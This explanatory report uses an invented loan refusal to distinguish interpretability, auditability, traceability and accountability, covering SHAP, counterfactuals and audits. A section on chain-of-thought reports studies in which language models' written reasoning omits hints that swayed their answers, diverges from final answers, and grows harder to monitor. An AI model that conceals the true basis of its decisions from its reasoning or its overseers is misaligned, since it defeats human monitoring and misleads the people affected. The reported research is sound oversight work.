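# Auditability, interpretability and traceability of automated systems, and why none alone secures accountability

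## What do the three terms mean, and what is accountability?

Software now makes or shapes many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a job interview. Laws, ethics guidelines and company policies commonly call for this software to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it works; auditable, meaning that outsiders can check it against a standard; and traceable, meaning that records show what it did. The same documents usually include accountability, sometimes as a fourth requirement and sometimes as the result of the other three. But accountability is a relationship in which one party has to answer to another, and the other three are properties of the software that supply information for that relationship.

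### One refusal, three questions

In an invented case, a lender scores loan applications with a model it bought from a software company. One applicant's score falls below the cut-off, a credit officer who could override the result lets it stand, and the lender refuses the loan. The automated system is the software together with the people and procedures around it, including the credit officer and the rule about overrides. The software company is the provider because it built the model, and the lender is the deployer because it uses the model on people.

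An applicant asks why a lender turned her down. A regulator asks whether the lender's model is lawful. Months later, after a run of complaints about one Tuesday, an investigator asks what happened that day.

The applicant's question calls for interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Mittelstadt writes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that, at the far end of the scale, a human can understand the full set of causes of a given output. But the applicant receives an explanation, which is an account of how or why a particular output came about, given to a particular audience. The engineers may understand the model even if the lender sends only a form letter. The letter may also be wrong. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what the model did or merely sounds plausible. A clear letter is still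 unfaithful if it attributes a refusal to a short credit history when the actual reason was the applicant's postcode.

The regulator needs an audit, which examines a system against a standard fixed beforehand and ends in a finding. Auditability is the property of a system and its operator that makes such an examination possible. The definition includes the operator because an audit also depends on access. If the lender will not let the regulator run test applications or see past outcomes, even an ordinary model cannot be audited. Software can collect much of the evidence, but its output is only an input to the audit, as the governance survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) notes, because an institution has to set the scope, the auditor's authority and independence, and the process for remedies.

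The investigator needs traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did, which versions and data it used, and on whose authority it acted. These records are mostly logs, which are time-ordered records of events that the system writes as it runs. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if nothing that happened is missing from it. A log can have integrity without being complete. If the lender's software stores every score but has no field for the credit officer's review, every entry can be intact, but the investigator cannot tell whether the officer ever opened the file.

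| | Interpretability | Auditability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the lender's case | Why did the lender refuse me? | Is the model lawful? | What happened that Tuesday? |
| What it examines | How the model turns inputs into outputs | Design, data and results, against a fixed standard | Events, versions, data and approvals |
| Who uses it | Engineers and credit officers; applicants, through an explanation | Regulators, outside auditors, internal audit teams | Investigators, courts, the lender's own staff |
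| When | While building the model, and when someone questions a decision | Before release, or at intervals afterwards | After the event, from records that the system kept at the time |
| What it yields | An understanding from which someone can write an explanation | A finding on whether the system meets the standard | A reconstruction of what the system did |

### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability starts from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, called the word "accountability" "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and set out to define it narrowly enough to test. On his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor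 must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

Each part excludes something that people often call accountability. The actor must be an identified person or organisation, not a model. In the lender's case, it takes some work to settle whether the actor is the lender, the software company or the credit officer. The actor must also have a duty to explain and justify its conduct. A press release doesn't meet this requirement, because the lender is free to choose what to say and addresses nobody in particular. The forum must be able to question whether the actor's information is adequate and its conduct legitimate, and then to pass judgement. Finally, it must be possible for the judgement to have consequences.

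Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility, even if never used, distinguishes being held to account from a non-committal provision of information. He then broadens "sanctions" to "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often secure redress. However, he also counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as a consequence, and by that measure almost any large lender would seem to face consequences. The definition is narrow mainly because of its other conditions.

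When this scheme is applied to automated systems, it is unclear whether the applicant is part of the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) includes her, on the ground that suffering harm through someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the affected public as a third party, alongside the actor and the forum, and gives courts the role of arbiter when the public contests a harm. The three-party account fits the lender better, because if the lender ignores the applicant's letters, nothing follows until a court, a regulator or an ombudsman takes up her complaint.

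### What the three properties add to the relation

Traceability helps to identify the actor and establish what the conduct was. An interpretable model gives the lender some chance of explaining its conduct correctly. Auditability lets a forum check the lender's account against a standard without taking the lender's word for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly volume, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes accountability as involving establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, applying normative standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it, and building the capability to sanction. The three properties help to establish the facts and, through audits, to apply the standards, but they do not provide the capability to sanction.

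Suppose the lender publishes a scorecard that anyone can read, opens its files to any competent auditor and keeps flawless logs, in a country with no lending regulator and no right of complaint. The applicant could find out everything about her refusal, but nobody would be obliged to answer her, and the lender would face no consequences if the refusal proved indefensible. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to record-keeping, states the same limit: any record-keeping can support accountability where the records help someone give an account to a forum.

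Auditability comes closest to supplying the missing parts of accountability, because auditors question and judge, and Bovens lists audit offices among the possible forums. But a system can be auditable without anyone auditing it. In Bovens's account, audit chambers can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

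*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* reports that advocates of Bovens's approach consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. They seem right that the two are not sufficient, but it is less certain that they are necessary. A court can still demand reasons from a lender that has an opaque model and no records, hear none, and rule against the lender for that. The court would be judging the lender's silence rather than its decision to refuse the loan, which is a poor sort of accountability, but every part of Bovens's relation is present. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, hold that transparency, interpretability and reviewability themselves depend on accountability, because they have little practical effect unless someone can hold an organisation accountable for failing to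 provide them.

### Conflicting definitions

Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions for terms such as interpretability, transparency and explanation. Official documents have not settled these definitions either. The most influential European attempt is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. It lists transparency and accountability separately among its seven requirements. It places traceability under transparency, as a mechanism that helps achieve it. Auditability falls under accountability, where it plays a key role and "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes".

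In 2019 the group defined traceability, in a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, as being able to keep track of a system's data and of how people developed and deployed it. The glossary of its 2020 checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, instead defines it as the ability to follow a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making. Under the 2019 definition, the lender must be able to show how it came to be running this version of the model on that Tuesday, while under the 2020 definition it must be able to follow the applicant's income figure from her form to her score. An investigator would want both, and also the name of whoever had authority to let the refusal stand, which neither definition includes.

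The group's other terms overlap too. Its 2019 account of explainability includes traceability, because it requires decisions that human beings can understand and trace. The 2020 glossary defines interpretability as comprehensibility, explainability or understandability, but also has a separate entry for explainability.

Researchers disagree about whether the terms nest. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the clearest nested account. They treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms and place both inside transparency, which contributes to traceability, auditability and, at the top, accountability. They acknowledge that others arrange the terms differently, and think the differences matter only as a sign of how little consensus there is. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, take the opposite view,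 defining auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable".

The two camps are closer than their wording suggests, since both could accept that understanding a model makes it easier to audit. Beaudouin and colleagues write of one thing *contributing* to another, which is weaker than saying it is required. Verma and colleagues call transparency and explainability critical contributory factors in effective auditing, and count the opacity of complex models among the significant barriers to it.

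The arrangement still matters, because a reader who takes the nested diagram as a sequence of steps will draw false inferences from it. An auditor doesn't have to understand the model. The regulator in the lender's case could submit thousands of paired applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and compare the outcomes without looking inside the model. Nor does being interpretable bring a model closer to being traceable, since even a very short scorecard may leave no record of having run. The order can even reverse. Mittelstadt notes that without the right data nobody can compute an explanation after the model has produced its output, so explaining a past refusal depends on traceability, which the nested account places further up. The independent definitions handle these dependencies better, because they run in several directions and vary with the task.

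Confusion also arises because some sources define one term so broadly that it includes another. The glossary of EIRA, a European Union reference architecture for IT systems, defines auditability as the ability to provide a complete and accurate record of all activities, a definition that describes traceability. *Accountability in AI*, a course page from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. It uses auditability to cover both the documentation of every stage of a project and the justifiability of its outcomes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes both traceability and the attribution of responsibility in auditability, while the computer scientist Joshua Kroll extends traceability to include understanding a system's outputs through the process that produced the system.

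Accountability is sometimes defined as little more than traceability. A joint EU–US terminology from 2023, reproduced in the *Glossary of Terms* of the NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, gives the word two meanings. In governance, it is an obligation to account for one's activities. In a "systems context", it refers to systems or actions that someone can trace uniquely to a given entity. Under the systems meaning, the lender is fully accountable for the refusal once its name is in the log.

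From here on, this report uses the terms in their narrow senses. Interpretability concerns understanding the model, auditability concerns examining the system against a standard, and traceability concerns reconstructing events from records. Confusing them can mislead regulators. For example, a lender that advertises an "auditable" system in EIRA's sense has promised only a good log, but a regulator who takes the word in its ordinary sense will think the lender has also promised that outsiders may test the model and that a standard exists to test it against.

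### Transparency, explanation and justification

Transparency is the word people most often use in place of all three terms. It means that information about a system is open to people outside it. Beaudouin and colleagues stress that this information need not be easy to understand. A lender that published its source code and all its model's parameters would be highly transparent, but an applicant it refused still might not know why. Publication would not be an audit either, because it does not require anyone to compare the code with a standard, and it would not show which version of the system handled her application. Each of the three can also exist without public disclosure. A regulator can audit in confidence, and the 2020 *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* accepts that auditability does not always require open access to a company's intellectual property. Bovens regards open government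 as a very important prerequisite for accountability but not as sufficient, because openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

The distinction between explanation and justification is harder to maintain, partly because people ordinarily use "explanation" for both. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) acknowledges that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally mean the reasons or justifications for it, but uses the word to mean a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from inputs to a conclusion. British guidance combines the two ideas. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) states that the primary aim of explaining such a decision is "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects.

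A justification gives reasons why a decision was acceptable under a rule. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri to distinguish explaining a decision, which means identifying the factors that led to it, from justifying it, which also means saying why the outcome is right and just. The paper also quotes Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason usually invokes a rule or principle broader than the decision. A description of a model's workings, however detailed, therefore can't justify a decision, because it contains only facts about one piece of software and the rule has to come from outside it. On credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports the view of legal philosophers that an explanation of an algorithm's decision shows how the decision was arrived at, "not why it was taken".

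Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that it refused her loan because of her postcode. That explanation is faithful, but if the law forbids the use of postcodes, it is also an admission of fault. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. The applicant's case supports this, because to challenge the refusal she has to know which rule the lender thinks it was following. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also treat explanation and justification as separate.

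Some philosophers would go further and replace explanation with justification. Muralidharan, Savulescu and a co-author argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves procedural fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to contest decisions better than seeing into the algorithm does. They have a point, since a person refused a loan may care little about model weights. But a lender's model could reject an applicant because of her postcode, and reject her solvent neighbours for the same reason. If her debts also exceeded a legal limit for safe lending, the lender could still justify the refusal, and everyone could agree that it was correct. Only a faithful explanation would reveal that the model had used her postcode. Bovens's actor has to explain *and* justify, and the lender here could do either without the other.

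## What does interpretability show about a decision?

A credit score does not by itself show which facts about the applicant produced it. If the lender's model is simple enough, a person can read the reasons directly from it. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct them by running the model on altered applications, examining its internal calculations or, if it is a language model, reading the text it wrote before its answer. These methods address somewhat different questions, and they can yield different reasons for the same refusal.

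### Models that a person can read

The simplest readable model is a points scorecard. Suppose the lender gives 40 points for having no missed payments on earlier debts, 30 for an income above a set level and 10 for three years at the same address, and lends to anyone with at least 50. The applicant has recently missed payments and has a low income, but has lived at the same address for three years, so she gets 10 points and is refused. She can add up the score herself and see how many points she lost on each fact and that nothing else counted. She can also work out the result for any other applicant.

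Mittelstadt calls this intrinsic interpretability, because the designer achieves it by keeping the model simple. He notes that one person can grasp a whole model only if it has few inputs and few interactions between them. Post hoc interpretability means analysing a model after training, without simplifying it. Most post hoc explanations are local, meaning they explain a single output rather than the whole model.

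A plain scorecard can't represent interactions between factors. It adds up points, so arrears lower the score by 40 points whatever the applicant earns, even though they may be a much worse sign in someone with a low income. More complicated models can pick up such combinations automatically, which is one reason lenders might want them, but the combinations also make those models hard to explain.

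### Dividing a risk estimate among the facts

Suppose the lender instead uses a model that estimates each applicant's risk of default and turns a high risk into a low score. The estimate is 0.50 for the applicant, who has a low income and arrears. It would be 0.10 with neither fact, 0.16 with only the low income, and 0.30 with only the arrears. An attribution method divides the 0.40 rise from 0.10 to 0.50 between the two facts.

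Each fact's share depends on which one comes first. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each fact's share over every possible order. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a payoff among the members of a coalition.

| Order | Income adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34 |
| Arrears first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
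| Average (Shapley value) | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The method assigns 0.13 to income and 0.27 to arrears, which add up to 0.40. But on its own, income raises the estimate by only 0.06, and arrears by only 0.20. The remaining 0.14 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions. That makes the equal split a respectable convention, but no part of the model contains an "income effect" of 0.13.

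The same averaging works for any number of inputs, but twenty inputs produce about a million combinations of present and absent facts. Software such as SHAP, a popular tool for computing these values, therefore uses sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The figure of 0.10 also depends on who the applicant is compared with, which the figure itself doesn't show. The model cannot run with the income field missing, so the software has to fill in a value, usually from a reference set of other people. The calculation above compares her with people who have ordinary incomes and no arrears, but the lender could choose a different comparison.

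| Reference group | Their estimated risk | Income receives | Arrears receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, no arrears | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Low income, no arrears | 0.16 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary income, arrears | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Every row describes the same model and the same refusal, and the arithmetic is correct in each. When the reference group shares the applicant's low income, income can't explain why she did worse than they did, so it receives no attribution. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing income could truthfully cite the second row. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, produced the same effect with a toy dataset of two population groups. When they changed the reference set from one group to the whole dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other.

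### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as "with this income you would have been accepted". Software finds one by searching for the closest alternative application that the model accepts. Mittelstadt proposed the idea with Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. It appeals to lenders because they don't have to disclose the model.

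Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 0.35. An ordinary income would have lowered the applicant's estimate to 0.30, and clear payment records would have lowered it to 0.16. Either change would have got her the loan, so the lender could mention just one and still be telling the truth. If the limit is 0.25, a higher income alone is not enough. The Shapley values are the same under both limits because they describe the estimate, which does not depend on the limit. Under the lower limit, an applicant who learned that income made up a third of the rise in her risk could find better-paid work, apply again and still be refused.

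Counterfactuals are therefore better at showing the applicant what she should do next than at showing whether the lender made a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that, under certain conditions, they capture the facts that made the difference, but finds them an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. Suppose the arrears belong to another woman with the same name. "With this income you would have been accepted" is still true, but it leads the applicant to try to earn more money when she should be correcting a record. If the lender had mentioned the arrears, she would have spotted the error at once. So a counterfactual can expose a data error only if it happens to name the field that contains it. The paper proposes changing how lenders and others use counterfactuals rather than giving them up.

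### When the lender picks the explanation

Bordt and colleagues base a general objection on this freedom of choice. They distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can find. A lender that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to offer real insight and some incentive to make the decision impossible to contest.

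The lender's stake in the explanation would not alone disqualify it, since courts regularly hear witnesses who have an interest in the case. But a witness's account can be compared with what happened, whereas Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" to compare an explanation with. Each explanation method highlights some property of the model, and many choices of property are defensible. If the lender picks the explanation that suits it, nobody can show that it should have picked another.

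In experiments on standard datasets, four attribution methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction about one person by one model. On the German Credit dataset, which has twenty facts about each borrower, a common type of black-box model (one that people cannot read) had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model on that dataset also worked for another, even where the two models had reached the same decision. These results show that a self-interested lender has many explanations to choose from, but they do not show how often lenders exploit this.

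An explanation can mislead even when the lender is honest. On a breast cancer dataset, researchers compared SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but they have to test it against the model to judge whether it is faithful.

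Bordt and colleagues think such tests make the explanation superfluous, because an examiner who can run the model on any application can look for discrimination directly and would do better to ignore the lender's explanations. Auditors do use interpretability tools, but they decide for themselves how to use them. The argument is persuasive for a regulator, but less so for an applicant, who can't run the model and wants to know about one refusal.

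One reply to the main objection is that the law could remove the lender's discretion by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group. A rule could stop a lender from choosing whichever method suits it, even if other rules would be equally reasonable. Bordt and colleagues consider uniquely reasonable defaults very hard to find, but accounting standards also contain many conventions that could have been different. The lender would still control the model, though, and so have some control over what the prescribed method produces.

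Another reply is that some explanations can be checked. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that nobody can properly contest a decision using a post hoc explanation, because nothing formally ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the decision. It adds that slightly different inputs can yield very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. This instability is a serious problem for attributions, but the first claim is too strong for counterfactuals. If a lender claims that a higher income would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can enter that income and see whether the model accepts the application. A lender that invents a counterfactual therefore risks being caught, though it can still leave out one that would help the applicant.

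The mathematical results support the critics. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanation methods, including counterfactuals, are uninformative if one assumes little or nothing about the model. They become informative when the model is simple in some respect. SHAP explanations, for example, are informative for shallow decision trees. An explanation of one decision can then support conclusions about the model, but a person could perhaps have read the model directly.

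A more radical reply is to drop the demand for faithfulness. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out that in Bovens's scheme a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and has no access to unobservable inner processes. They propose treating the reasons an AI system generates as an account of its conduct, even if it produced them after the fact. This proposal has some merit, because a lender that gives arrears as its reason has committed itself, and a court can ask why it lent to other people with arrears. But the forum in Bovens's scheme can also ask whether the information is adequate, and it can't do that if any account is acceptable.

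In their own experiments, they gave three language models 100 moral dilemmas and found that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) shifted the models' stated reasons from complying with safety rules to self-interest. Standing instructions, known as a system prompt, could override this shift. Since the deployer often writes those instructions, a lender with a stake in the outcome would have the same influence over a language model's reasons as it has over the settings of SHAP.

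### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the lender has such a model read each application file and recommend a decision. The credit officer can read the reasoning, and the applicant gets a letter based on the final answer. The reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its recommendation.

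Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported an early test of this kind. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

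*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of swayed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Among the kinds of hint, the share was lowest for appeals to consistency, at 35.5%. Training method and model family predicted the share better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little because the share also depends on how one classifies the reasoning. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

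The letter may disclose less than the reasoning does. In a keyword analysis, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The figure was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model whose reasoning had acknowledged hints most often in *Lie to Me*. These results may not carry over from exam questions to loan files, but if they do, a postcode could appear in the reasoning that the lender keeps and be missing from the letter that it sends.

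Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what the hint test measures. Any short text must leave out most of a network's calculation, so they argue that an omitted hint may show that the reasoning is incomplete rather than false. They took texts that had failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these texts passed another test.

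Repeated sampling of the reasoning gave mixed results. When a hint was attributed to a professor, one small model mentioned it at least once in sixteen attempts in about 90% of cases, but two others did so in less than 50%. Repetition hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting or metadata. An incomplete account is different from a false one, and the difference matters to researchers who want to know whether written reasoning contributes to the answer. It is little comfort to the applicant if the account omits only the postcode, because that is the factor that concerns her. The model also refused her only once, so she has one account of the decision rather than sixteen.

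Researchers can examine a neural network's internal calculations instead of relying on its written reasoning. The network passes its input through many layers of calculation, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Zaman and Srivastava traced a hint through these layers, even when the written reasoning omitted it, using the logit lens, a method that translates the intermediate numbers into the words they make most likely. They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it, and found that the reasoning could carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. This comes closer to showing what caused an answer than reading the text does. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model may not have, and someone would still have to explain the research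 finding to the applicant.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

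One of those properties is a model's need to write out its working. Recent models can solve considerably harder problems than earlier ones without doing so, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests. A loan decision is probably not a hard problem for such a model, so it could reach its recommendation without any written steps. Anything it did write would then be closer to an explanation composed for a reader than to a record of how it reached the decision. A monitor that reads thousands of these texts may still catch misconduct even if many are incomplete, but someone who has to explain a single refusal has only one text to work from.

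### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper in favour of readable models. She argued that a simplified model that stands in for a complicated one must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, a lender could use it instead. This argument applies to tools that approximate a model, but less to counterfactuals, which make one claim about one case. She also argued that people overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using a simple model. For data in tables with meaningful columns, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

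Loan applications are data with meaningful columns, so Rudin's case for readable models is strong for the lender. An experiment by Bordt and colleagues similarly found that linear regression, a readable method, performed about as well on a diabetes dataset as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions. A lender that insists on a black box should show what it gains from it. Rudin's argument is weaker for tasks that involve free text or images, which have no such columns.

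Bordt and colleagues reach a position close to Rudin's. They write that if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to the deployer of a black box, the only solution is to forbid black boxes and favour models that are readable or otherwise constrained. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but say they know of no research that has tested such models in an adversarial setting. Readable models may still leave room for manipulation. If several scorecards predict default equally well, the lender can choose among them, so it exercises discretion in designing the model rather than in explaining its decisions. A scorecard is also hard to read if one of its lines, such as "external risk score", is itself opaque.

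### Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

Much of the appeal of readable models comes from the idea that a person who understands a model will notice when it goes wrong. The credit officer in the lender's case is there to notice such errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online.

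Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a model. Each participant saw a formula with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Within each group, the researchers showed the formula's weights to some participants and hid them from others. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

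In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the open two-input formula understood it in the sense that they were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people with the closed eight-input model followed theirs, although participants would on average have done better by copying their model.

The last apartment was chosen to make the formula fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the weight on bathrooms, corrected the price *less* than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

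The remaining experiments suggest that this happened because people busy reading a formula overlook unusual cases. In the third, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and those with the open formula then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that certain apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of the open formula essentially disappeared. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures, though the researchers had not set out to test for this pattern.

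The participants were lay people paid a few dollars to price apartments, and a credit officer who has used the same scorecard for years may do better. The experiments also used linear formulas, not language models or SHAP charts. But they show that explaining to people how a model works doesn't always improve their supervision of it. For the lender, they suggest flagging unusual applications and having the officer assess an application before seeing its score, neither of which requires a more readable model.

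### What an understood model leaves out

Suppose the lender adopts the scorecard, the applicant understands every line, and the officer is alert. The applicant knows that arrears took 40 points off her score. She doesn't know who decided that the model should predict default rather than, for example, whether the repayments would cause her hardship. She also can't tell from the card that the provider trained the model only on past borrowers, so the model had no data on how people whom lenders had turned away would have repaid. The card doesn't show why the pass mark is 50 or who could have waived it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients, was unlawful even though anyone could follow its rule.

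Kroll (2018) centres his argument in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* on these omissions. He calls the claim that nobody can understand an automated system a "category error", because those who make it look for understanding in the mechanism when responsibility lies with the people who designed the system and put it to use. Someone judged the system fit for its purpose, and their reasons can be examined however complicated the model is. If the organisation had no such reasons and simply applied a learning method to whatever data it had, Kroll considers that malpractice rather than inscrutability.

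His credit examples show what a description of the mechanism can miss. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often. Even a completely accurate explanation of its decisions would not make it a good model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could buy some. In another example, a scoring system underrates a minority group. Raising the group's scores might lead lenders to lend to members who cannot repay, and the resulting defaults would harm the same community. To choose a remedy, the agency has to decide what outcome it wants, which no attribution method can determine.

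Kroll would instead ask the lender who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. He believes that responsible organisations leave records of such decisions, and he would have policy require those records rather than an explanation of each output.

This is a convincing answer to a lender that pleads helplessness because its model is too complex, since the lender chose to buy that model. The answer holds even though Bordt and colleagues found that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, because the lender still had reasons for deploying such a model. It is weaker as a substitute for explaining individual decisions. Kroll argues that an individual right to explanation sidesteps unfairness between groups and does not give people real understanding of particular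 decisions. But design records would not help the applicant who was refused because her file contains another woman's arrears, even if the lender had documented every choice impeccably.

Kroll also concedes that although design information almost always exists, it generally does not reach the people who need it for review. He therefore wants outsiders to measure systems as well, by their inputs, outputs and effects on people.

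## What does an audit establish?

An audit establishes only whether a system meets the standard it was tested against, and the finding is only as reliable as the evidence the auditor could get. If an auditor tests the lender's model for sex discrimination and finds none, the model may still be inaccurate, and the applicant's file may still contain another woman's arrears.

### From a standard to a finding

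The regulator in the lender's case first needs a standard more specific than "the model must be fair", because two competent auditors could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the model meets it. Something similar happened with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk far more often than white people. Verma and colleagues cite this as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides were broadly right about the figures. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards, so somebody has to choose between them, preferably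 before seeing the results.

The regulator here chooses a rule it can check by calculation, which requires the lender to approve women at no less than four fifths of the rate at which it approves men. It then sets the audit's scope by choosing which loan product, months, model version and stages of the process to examine. If the scope ends at the model's score, the audit will miss any disparity that arises later because the credit officer waives refusals mostly for men.

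For evidence, the regulator needs every application from those months, its outcome, and the applicant's sex, which the lender may never have recorded. It also needs some assurance that the lender has left nothing out. Evidence produced by the audited system can contain that system's errors, as it did when Britain's Post Office checked its branches' cash against figures from its faulty Horizon software. The regulator then tests the evidence against the standard and reports its finding, ideally with a statement of how certain it is.

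### Who carries out the audit

The lender's own staff can audit the model before anyone uses it on applicants, when mistakes are easiest to fix. They can read the code and question the engineers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) summarise a five-stage framework for internal audits: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and other artifacts, testing, and reflection. The framework assumes that everyone cooperates. But Verma and colleagues say that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent.

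External auditors include commercial firms, university researchers and campaign groups. They have less reason to protect the model, but a firm paid by the lender has some reason to avoid losing the contract. Uninvited researchers may see only public information. In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations called notified bodies, which assess some high-risk systems before they go on the market.

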